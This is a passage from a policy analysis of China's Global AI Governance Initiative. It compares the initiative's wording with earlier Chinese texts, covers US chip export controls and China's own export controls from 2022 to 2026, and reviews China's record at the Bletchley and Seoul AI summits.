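| Institution | "an international mechanism with broad participation" | "an international institution to govern AI", discussed at the UN | More specific |
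| Economic pressure | "unilateral sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction" | "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | Long-arm jurisdiction dropped, monopolies new |
| Blocs | "bloc confrontation" | "exclusive groups" | Reworded |
| Indivisible security | "the principle of indivisible security" | None | Dropped |
| Human control | None | "AI always remains under human control" | New |
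| Testing | None | "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | New |
| Open source | None | AI available "under open-source terms" | New |

China and many UN documents use "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions and trade restrictions imposed without a Security Council mandate. The term fits export controls on chips better than "sanctions" does.

The initiative omits the principle of indivisible security, which is surprising because the principle would have supported either reading. Chinese officials have not given a reason. Russia had used the phrase to justify its position on Ukraine, making it awkward for any text that sought support in Europe, and this may explain the omission.

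The last three rows are new only by comparison with the concept paper. Risk-tiered management and human control both come from the Chinese government's 2022 paper on AI ethics, as does much of the GAIGI's language on accountability and ethics reviews. The GSI supplied the general principles about relations between states, and the ethics paper supplied most of the content about AI. Because the safety proposals did not come from the GSI, it offers only limited evidence of China's view of AI risk.

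### Counting the recommendations

Readers who want to know which concern dominates can sort the eleven recommendations by what most of the sentences in each one ask for.

| Main concern | Recommendations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and rights | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 4 |
| Safety and control | 3, 5, 10 | 3 |
| Equality and access | 4, 11 | 2 |
| Sovereignty | 2 | 1 |
| Institutions | 9 | 1 |

Two of these classifications are debatable. The recommendation on terrorists and military AI opens with a long sentence about peace, justice and other shared values, and a reader who gave that sentence more weight would put the recommendation under ethics. The recommendation on developing countries ends with the proposed UN institution and could go under institutions. With both changes, the count becomes five for ethics, two for safety, two for institutions, and one each for access and sovereignty.

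The initiative has three recommendations on safety and two on equality and access, but the two groups are about the same length in the English text, at 177 and 182 words respectively. The recommendation on equal rights to AI is the longest of the eleven.

It is also the only one with two sentences of opposition. Four sentences in the GAIGI begin with "We oppose" or "We also oppose", and the Chinese version has the same four:

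- Using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' affairs
- Drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development
- Creating barriers and disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures
- Stealing, leaking or otherwise illegally collecting and using personal information

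Half of the Initiative's explicit statements of opposition concern technology blocs and trade restrictions, and none concern building dangerous AI. The Initiative uses its strongest verb, "oppose," for actions it accuses other governments of taking, and presents its safety requests as advice to everyone.

The Chinese text is harsher than the English. It uses the word *eyi*, "maliciously", for both obstructing other countries' AI and cutting the supply chain, and the English translation omits it both times. The Chinese sentence on public opinion also condemns using an AI "technological advantage" for manipulation, which points at whichever country leads in AI, while the English version refers only to "AI technologies".

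The other two oppositions would also constrain China, if anyone could enforce them. A ban on AI disinformation abroad applies to Chinese agencies as much as American ones. The Chinese version of the sovereignty recommendation, unlike the English, says that AI suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of the buyer's laws, which would bind Chinese exporters. This is one of the few places where the GAIGI asks something specific of Chinese companies.

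Three of the GAIGI's recommendations deal with safety and the longest deals with access, so it would be hard to maintain that the initiative is only a protest against chip controls or only about safety. But the number and length of the recommendations don't show which concern mattered more to the drafters. A government could surround one demand that matters to it with ten that require nothing of it, or add a routine complaint to a sincere proposal, and the totals would look the same.

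### The safety passages

The GAIGI's most general safety language is the phrase "unpredictable risks" in its preamble. Li Yan, a researcher at the state think tank CICIR, argued in 2024 that unpredictability is itself a reason for concern, because a risk nobody can foresee is high and harder to govern. Li recommended dividing the risks into those in the technology, in its applications, in the rules, and to society as a whole. The GAIGI does not make these distinctions.

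The initiative proposed risk-tiered testing, which means assessing how dangerous AI systems are and applying stricter controls to the more dangerous ones. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk soon after the launch, found this consistent with proposals from the United States, Britain and the European Union. But the initiative did not specify how many risk levels there should be, who would do the testing, or what should happen to a system that failed, so each government could set up its own tests and draw its own conclusions.

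The passage on terrorists, "extreme forces" and criminal groups doesn't specify how they might misuse AI, which could mean propaganda, fraud or help in making a biological weapon. It also leaves out governments. The Initiative asks states only for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, "especially" from major countries, a group that includes China. The 2021 position paper on military AI was firmer.

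The Initiative's strongest safety passage requires developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It covers every kind of AI and allows no exceptions. It could mean that an operator can always switch off a particular system, which good engineering might achieve, or that humanity must never lose control to AI in general, which might require developers not to build certain systems at all. The text does not indicate which meaning is intended.

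The GAIGI is less specific than China's earlier statements. Unlike the ethics paper, it addresses developers directly and gives governments no duty to make them comply. It also omits the ethics paper's advice on worst-case scenarios and early warning, as well as a request China had made at the Security Council three months earlier, that humanity keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In that July speech, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) also said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that leading technology companies should avoid developing risky technologies that could have serious consequences.

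The drafters softened China's complaints as well as its language about catastrophe. In the same speech, Zhang had accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony through "exclusive small clubs", but the GAIGI doesn't mention hegemony or refer to any country, even indirectly. The simplest explanation for both changes is that the drafters wanted a text that many governments could endorse, and removed whatever might start an argument. The softer language about catastrophe may therefore not mean that China had become less concerned about it.

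The Initiative still lacks most of what a policy against catastrophic AI risk would need. It names no catastrophic scenario and sets no threshold of computing power or ability above which stricter rules would apply. It calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but it does not propose that any outsider do so, which leaves no means of verification. It also proposes no limit on development. The phrase "adopt a gradual approach" comes from the recommendation on building consensus and refers to the pace of diplomacy, not of AI development.

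Huang also noticed that the official English text has "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety", and suggested that China might be turning to more pragmatic concerns. A later translation is evidence against this. The GAIGI calls for AI that is "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Shanghai Declaration, which a Chinese-hosted AI conference issued in July 2024, calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The Chinese versions use the same four nouns, and the first, formed from *anquan*, is translated as "secure" in one document and "safety" in the other.

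### Open source and misuse

The recommendation on equal rights calls for making AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". The preceding recommendation calls for keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals. These goals are hard to combine because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), anyone can copy the model, run it privately and train away its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the model or see who is using it.

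A government could reconcile access with safety by testing models and releasing only those that pass. The GAIGI contains the parts of such a policy, since it recommends both access and risk levels, but it does not connect them. Where access and safety overlap most directly, it calls for access without a safety condition.

Access was attractive to China because a published model, unlike a shipment of chips, cannot be stopped at customs. Huang read the call for open source as a criticism of the American approach to technology competition, made when China was behind on the most advanced systems. ChinaTalk's editor added that the call was awkward because the Cyberspace Administration had recently blocked Hugging Face, an American site where developers share open models.

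The Chinese government has since narrowed its position. Its AI action plan of July 2025 supports the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources and calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities. That leaves room to withhold a dangerous model, although the plan does not define what counts as sensitive.

### The timing

The United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the GAIGI. According to CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, US officials wanted to cut off China's access to the chips needed for high-end AI. China's commerce ministry denounced the new rules on the day of Xi's announcement.

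Chinese state media presented the two events as a pair. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) contrasted China's openness with an American "blockade". It quoted Sun Yuzhong, a computing researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who favoured raising the technological level of many countries over "hindering the development of others". Foreign observers also connected the two. The British think tank Chatham House, in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), described the GAIGI's opposition to barriers and coercive measures as "seemingly in a nod to the US efforts".

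The coincidence fits the anti-bloc reading but adds little to the evidence for it. China had invited foreign leaders to the forum before Washington published the rules, so Xi did not choose the date in response to them. Officials could have added a sentence overnight, but they had no need to, because the ethics paper and Zhang's July speech already contained the complaint. Both came after the first chip controls of October 2022, which more plausibly influenced the GAIGI than the previous day's update did.

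Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November, the month after China published the GAIGI. Huang thought the initiative helped China set the tone before that summit and before the G7, a group of rich democracies, resumed its own work on AI rules. In August Xi had also proposed an AI study group for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. A government that wants to shape the discussion of AI risk has reason to publish first, whether it is worried about the risk or about who writes the rules.

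China's decision to attend the summit is more informative, because a government that wanted only to protest against the new chip rules could have stayed away. Two days before the summit, Chatham House reported that Beijing had accepted an invitation but might still withdraw, particularly because of those rules. China did attend, and AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, reported that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, cited the GAIGI in his remarks at the opening session. China also joined the summit's declaration.

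Chinese officials did suggest afterwards that cooperation was conditional. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* reproduced remarks from a press event in Beijing on 24 November. Gao Lin, who headed a cybersecurity bureau at the Cyberspace Administration, asked, "if we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" This is the clearest statement by a Chinese official at the time that shared development comes before shared governance, and it supports the anti-bloc reading better than anything in the GAIGI itself. But China did not enforce this condition in 2023. At the same event, Liu Bochao of the industry ministry promised to pursue the AI dialogue that China and the United States had agreed to nine days earlier, although the chip controls were still in force.

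Earlier that month, Gao had also told Chinese standards experts that the GAIGI should guide the development of standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. This could affect how Chinese companies build AI. He also suggested featuring the initiative in international exchanges, discussing it at major events, and promoting it on various platforms.

### How analysts have read it

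Chinese scholars disagree about what the GAIGI is for. Backer (2024) collected and translated several of their essays, including Li Yan's, in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (Providing a Chinese Solution for Global AI Governance). In one, Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says that the main purpose is to prevent risks, which resembles the shared-risk reading, but Lang's examples are fake news, privacy and intellectual property. A Chinese statement that the GAIGI is about risk therefore does not necessarily mean catastrophic risk. Lang also thinks that countries able to manage risks should embrace them, and ends by recommending the holistic national security doctrine.

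Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, puts more weight on exclusion. Lu describes the GAIGI as an appeal on behalf of developing countries while Western states monopolise AI rule-making. The essay's examples of "small circles" include AUKUS (the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States) and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. Lu also argues that such groups magnify AI's dangers because rivalry between them hinders global governance. If that is right, opposing blocs is a way of reducing shared risk, and the two readings partly overlap. The argument would be more convincing if the GAIGI said what the excluded countries and the members of the circles should do together about the most dangerous systems.

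Lu also defends the lack of detail, arguing that a non-binding framework that sets only minimum standards lets countries with different political systems join and may break the deadlock in AI diplomacy. This is a reasonable way to begin negotiations, but it means that a government can endorse the GAIGI without changing how it builds or uses AI.

In *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, published by the Institute of Geoeconomics in December 2023, the Japanese political scientist Naoko Eto called the document short and lacking in depth. She paid more attention to how China presented it. Xi announced it himself, as he had the GSI, and chose an audience of developing countries. By contrast, the foreign minister launched China's 2020 data security initiative, which China rarely mentioned afterwards. Eto concluded that China sees AI rule-making as a competition, and that it benefits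 from keeping the position of a developing country while owning cutting-edge technology. She still thought some shared rules were possible, such as watermarks on AI-generated images.

Eto's account fits neither reading exactly, because a government can seek influence without caring much about AI catastrophe or chip controls. Later foreign critics have mostly taken the same view. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argued that Beijing has moved from exporting equipment to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance in order to entrench state control. He compared this to how the United States once shaped internet governance around its own values and its companies' interests. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy or its proposed institutions. Two months later, governments founded the World AI Cooperation Organization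 in Shanghai. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published by an Australian defence think tank after that summer's AI conference in Shanghai, described China's efforts as "largely self-serving" and meant to help China catch up in AI and export illiberal values.

The GAIGI's preamble welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals, and its recommendation on consensus encourages "multiple stakeholders". Critics sometimes overstate the initiative's emphasis on state control. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, the GAIGI stresses that countries should be the only participants in international cooperation on AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* more defensibly claims that China's proposals give nongovernmental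 actors limited attention and contain few commitments to individual rights. The GAIGI mentions privacy and discrimination but provides no remedy against governments.

By contrast, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the GAIGI among the evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. MIRI is an American organisation that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. The memo quotes the GAIGI on using AI to prevent AI risks and on a possible UN institution, but leaves out the four sentences of opposition. This selection fits the memo's purpose of collecting encouraging statements, but it makes the GAIGI look more like a safety document than it is.

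Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has expressed both concerns. In *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), written for the state broadcaster CGTN, Xiao called the GAIGI the "normative foundation" of China's approach and said that AI governance must not become "an instrument for technological containment". Xiao added that for many developing countries, uses such as health care and farming are more immediate than debates about frontier models. MIRI's memo quotes Xiao, from April 2025, urging China and the United States to build trust in order to "address the existential risks of AI".

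China's later texts drop some parts of the GAIGI and add new measures. The GAIGI condemned coercive measures, but the 2025 action plan contains no statement of opposition and instead calls on governments to lower and remove technical barriers. The plan adds the sharing of information about threats and a system for emergencies, but omits the GAIGI's sentence on human control. Xi brought that language back in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, quoted by MIRI. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems, so that AI would always be under human control.

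## Chip export controls, technology alliances and China's own trade restrictions

In its two initiatives, China objects to "long-arm jurisdiction", "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" without naming any country. Its officials have criticized the United States directly. On 17 November 2026, the day after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the new rule as economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, a charge China had made in its 2021 paper on military AI.

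"Coercive measures" refers above all to US export controls on advanced chips and the tools used to make them. "Exclusive groups" refers to the coalitions Washington has built around AI and its supply chains. "Unilateral" here means without a Security Council mandate, so it describes nearly every export control in the world, including China's own.

### The US controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first broad chip controls on China on 7 October 2022. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including some made abroad with American technology, or to supply a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to equip Chinese factories that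 made advanced processors or memory. The bureau would normally refuse a licence if a Chinese company owned the factory.

The 2022 rule defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing versions for China with slower connections and much the same processing power. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap by dropping connection speed from the definition and restricting any chip that exceeded either of two limits, one on total performance and one on "performance density" (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The second limit was meant to prevent future workarounds.

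Under the 2023 rules, firms headquartered in China also needed a licence for controlled chips anywhere in the world, so they could no longer buy them through foreign subsidiaries without one. The bureau extended the licence requirement to all countries under a US arms embargo and exempted chips for consumer products. It did not restrict renting chips over the internet, but it asked for public comment on the risks.

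Officials gave mainly military reasons for the controls. In 2022 the bureau said China used such chips to produce "advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction" and to commit human rights abuses. In 2023 it added that advanced AI could speed up military planning and help with radar, jamming and signals intelligence. The bureau did not mention in either announcement that people might lose control of an AI system.

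The policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some powerful AI models. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Over the summer it let H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue.

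In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they held at least a half stake (International Trade Insights, 2025). The rule lasted six weeks before Washington suspended it as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, unless extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

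### Licensed sales of the H200

After a summit with Xi in late 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip well above the H20 though no longer Nvidia's best. The formal change came in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence for such a chip. They would now judge each application separately if the seller met certain conditions:

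- Sales to China must not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of its shipments to US customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm their performance.

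Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that H200 chips bound for China passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the sales and argued that conceding the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry.

China then declined most of what Washington offered. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that more Chinese buyers had licences but that deliveries were still negligible. In August Beijing began to approve imports case by case, starting with the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each reportedly had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under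 case-by-case import licenses*). *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) cited two unnamed sources as saying that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. It attributed the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, and noted that Chinese technology firms wanted the chips.

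Nvidia stopped selling licensed chips to China that month. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed "a paucity of orders" from China. He said the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence.

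### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

By 2026 the largest remaining gap in the export controls was rented computing power. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still train a model on the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. US officials also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

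The administration first closed a smaller gap. On 31 May 2026, the bureau issued guidance confirming that Chinese companies' overseas units also needed licences (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). That requirement dated from 2023, but the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure what still applied.

The larger change, a rule on remote access, came on 16 November. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The bureau added, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

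Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. That is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a large training cluster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained that operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites, and that it also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit had 90 days to obtain a licence.

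Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in America are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports, and so are the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

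The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States thus tightened controls on hardware while dropping a control on the trained models that a terrorist or hostile army would actually use.

### Washington's case and Beijing's

The best argument for the controls is that the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a model that finds flaws in another country's power grid, and a seller cannot tell which the buyer intends. An inspector may not be able to find out afterwards either. In 2022 the bureau adopted a policy of restricting companies whose governments blocked its inspections. Chips are also easier to control than software or knowledge, because few companies make them and officials can count them. Anyone who accepts a limit on shipments has reason to accept the later rules too, since a rented chip does the same work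 as an imported one.

Some American officials have tied the controls to dangers that all countries face. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cited weapons of mass destruction and powerful cyberattacks among the threats from AI in the wrong hands. Bessent argued in November 2026 that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

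Chinese officials usually criticize export controls in stock phrases. Commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian complained of controls "under the pretext of national security" in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). After the November rule, the ministry also said that Washington was interfering in normal trade between Chinese firms and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

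American documents support a stronger version of this case than the ministry made. The controls depend mostly on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese hospital software firm needs a licence much as an arms maker does. A Malaysian business must ask Washington for permission before it uses its own machines to serve a Chinese customer, which fits well with China's broad use of the term "long-arm jurisdiction". The stated aims also go beyond security. The Biden White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and the January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

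Washington has also bargained with the controls. It suspended the Affiliates Rule in a trade deal and took a share of the proceeds from sales of the H20 and H200. When Trump was asked in November 2026 about delays in restricting Megaspeed, he suggested that his commerce secretary might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government does not normally sell exemptions from a rule against a grave danger. Officials can defend the H200 sales on competitive grounds, because it was a second-tier chip and selling it kept Chinese laboratories dependent on an American supplier, but none of the licence conditions concerns the safety of the models buyers will train.

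The military argument for the controls holds despite these objections. China's armed forces would benefit from better AI, and the United States has an ordinary interest in not supplying it. The claim that the controls protect the whole world is weaker, because the rules were designed mostly to preserve an American lead.

### Pax Silica and the unsent letter

The main American grouping is Pax Silica, which covers the AI supply chain from minerals to chips and data centres. Washington founded it in December 2025 with six partners: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), the Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, backed by Washington, gained 35 signatories in June.

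Pax Silica is an "exclusive group" in some senses but not others. China is outside it, and the State Department says one of its aims is to reduce "coercive dependencies", a phrase that fits reliance on Chinese minerals. But its membership more than tripled in eight months, and it does not simply share technology among members and deny it to others. Members do not get American chips automatically, and the November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore, a founding member.

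The State Department came closer to China's description in a draft letter that warned the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives" and added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft named neither China nor the World AI Cooperation Organization, which by then had 38 members, but ChinaTechNews had little doubt about the target. The department had not sent the letter by mid-August 2026. An unsent draft shows what some officials wanted but does not commit the government, so it is weaker evidence of a forced choice than the chip rules are.

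Chinese commentators nevertheless treated the forced choice as policy. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, accused Washington of drawing "a digital curtain" to split the world market in two. The market for AI models has not split this way so far. According to Hugging Face figures cited by ChinaTechNews, developers downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, several times the 2026 totals for Google's and Meta's open models.

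### China's own export controls

China also restricts exports on security grounds. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, and dominates the supply of several other metals used in chips and weapons. Since 2023, its commerce ministry has placed export controls on a growing number of these materials.

| Announced | Materials | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
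| July 2023 | Gallium and germanium | Export licence from August 2023 |
| October 2023 | Several types of graphite | Export licence from December 2023 |
| August 2024 | Antimony and some superhard materials | Export licence from September 2024 |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Ban on exports to the United States |
| February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products | Export licence at once |
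| April 2025 | Seven medium and heavy rare earths, and magnets that contain them | Export licence at once |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, and some foreign goods with Chinese content | Export licence, in stages |

The ministry announced the graphite controls on 20 October 2023, two days after Xi presented the GAIGI, which opposes disrupting the AI supply chain. Graphite matters more for batteries than for AI, but the October 2025 measures dealt with AI directly. Foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The ministry would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

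China's December 2024 export ban had some reach abroad, because its commerce ministry threatened to hold companies in any country responsible if they passed the banned materials on to American buyers. China calls this technique "long-arm jurisdiction" when Washington uses it.

Chinese officials have defended these measures as lawful and similar to other countries' practice. They say that the materials have military uses, that China has a duty to prevent proliferation, and that civilian buyers who meet the requirements will get licences. They also present some of the measures as a response to American pressure. The December 2024 ban came a day after a new round of US chip controls, and the ministry accused Washington of turning trade into a weapon. In October 2025 it pointed to the Affiliates Rule, issued ten days before its own announcement, and said that the US control list had over 3,000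 items and China's only about 900.

Each defence has some merit. Gallium is useful in military radar, and the United States did impose broad chip controls nine months before China restricted gallium. But the two defences are hard to reconcile. If the October 2025 rules were necessary to keep rare earths out of foreign weapons, China should not have suspended them for a year in return for trade concessions, as it did the following month. It also suspended the ban on exports to the United States. Retaliation explains the suspensions better, but not all of China's restrictions. China limited rare earth exports long before the chip controls, and in 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against its quotas in a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan.

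The April 2025 licensing system remained in force. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that disputes over rare earths and advanced chips were still unresolved after Trump and Xi met in November 2026.

China's charge that Washington overstretches national security is awkward because China's own holistic national security doctrine covers some twenty fields, from food to the deep sea. A Chinese official could reply that the doctrine mostly concerns what a state does at home, whereas Washington stretches the concept to restrict companies in other countries. That distinction was reasonable in 2014, but it became much harder to maintain once China claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese metal.

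China's position is more consistent if read as an objection to its own exclusion from technology. The concept paper supports export controls for non-proliferation and condemns only unilateral ones, and Chinese officials classify their own measures as non-proliferation. Both China and the United States describe their own controls as security measures and the other's as coercion, and both have traded away controls in the same negotiation.

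### What opposition to the controls reveals about fear of AI

This inconsistency does not show that China is indifferent to AI catastrophe. The chip controls hurt Chinese companies and the Chinese military, so any government in Beijing would oppose them, whether or not it took the risk of runaway AI seriously. The protests are therefore weak evidence against the shared-risk reading, however often officials repeat them.

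A serious counterargument is that China's opposition to the controls shows it ranks access above safety, even if it cares about both. Computing power is probably the easiest ingredient of advanced AI to limit, and limiting it leaves fewer places where someone could train a dangerous system. It may also give safety researchers more time. If some controls reduce the risk for everyone, a government that put preventing catastrophe first might tolerate them despite their drawbacks, or at least ask for better ones. In the GAIGI, China asks for barriers to come down and proposes no limit on computing power to replace them.

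The American controls weaken this argument because they slow Chinese AI developers but not American ones, who lead the field. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of "super intelligence" and would not allow it. A Chinese official who feared losing control of AI could conclude that the chip rules affect who builds the most dangerous systems but do little to prevent them from being built. Washington has not offered China a bargain on chips comparable to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was fairer, at least on paper. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament.

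This reply justifies opposing the present controls, but it does not explain why China left reciprocal controls out of both initiatives. China could have proposed that every country license its largest training clusters, or that the United States and China accept the same ceiling. If Washington had refused, the proposal would have embarrassed Washington and done China little harm. The omission is modest evidence for the anti-bloc reading, though hardly any government was proposing such limits in 2023.

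Beijing's handling of the H200s in Hong Kong reveals more about its priorities than its protests do. By withholding approval, the government slowed its own AI companies to protect its chip industry and reduce its dependence on the United States. Nothing in the reports suggests that safety played any part in the decision.

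## What China signed and sponsored at AI summits and the United Nations

China wrote its two initiatives itself and could leave out any promise it did not want to make. At a summit or in the UN General Assembly, it has to accept, refuse or sit out wording that other governments helped to draft, so its record there is a better guide to what it will agree to. None of the texts from these meetings is legally binding, and signing one commits a government to little, so the texts that China declined matter as much as those it joined.

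### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced the GAIGI. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the summit's declaration. The declaration dealt mainly with "frontier" AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

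The declaration said this could happen if people misused a model on purpose, or if developers ran into "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means that a system pursues something other than what its makers wanted. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. China thus endorsed a more specific account of catastrophic risk than it had given in the GAIGI, which mentioned only "unpredictable risks" and a general duty to keep AI under human control.

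The declaration's commitments were much weaker than its warning might suggest. Governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a research network and develop their own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". They said companies building unusually powerful systems had a strong responsibility to test them. They set no limit on development and created no way to check compliance.

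Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation said AI governance affects the fate of all humanity. The delegation asked for stronger management of technological risks and more representation of developing countries. It also offered to work with others on carrying out the GSI and repeated the common security formula, although Xinhua's English report left out the word "comprehensive". According to AI Safety in China, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who spoke for China, also called for AI to remain under human control.

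Neither account contains a complaint about the newly tightened US chip controls. Wu's request that countries cooperate on the basis of "equality and mutual benefit" may have alluded to them, but he did not make their removal a condition. China signed a text written by a rival, at a summit the rival hosted, while the controls were in force, which is some of the best evidence for the shared-risk reading.

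China was not party to the summit's more practical agreement. On the second day, Britain gathered a smaller group of like-minded governments and AI companies to discuss testing models for dangerous abilities. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as parties, none of them Chinese. Britain chose the group, so China's absence does not mean it refused to join.

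### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two government texts, and China joined neither. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Ministers from a much larger group issued a second statement the next day.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended the Seoul summit in person and that China joined the discussions on safety. But China is not among the 27 countries it lists, along with the European Union, as signatories of the ministers' statement. The only other Bletchley signatories missing from the list are Brazil and Ireland.

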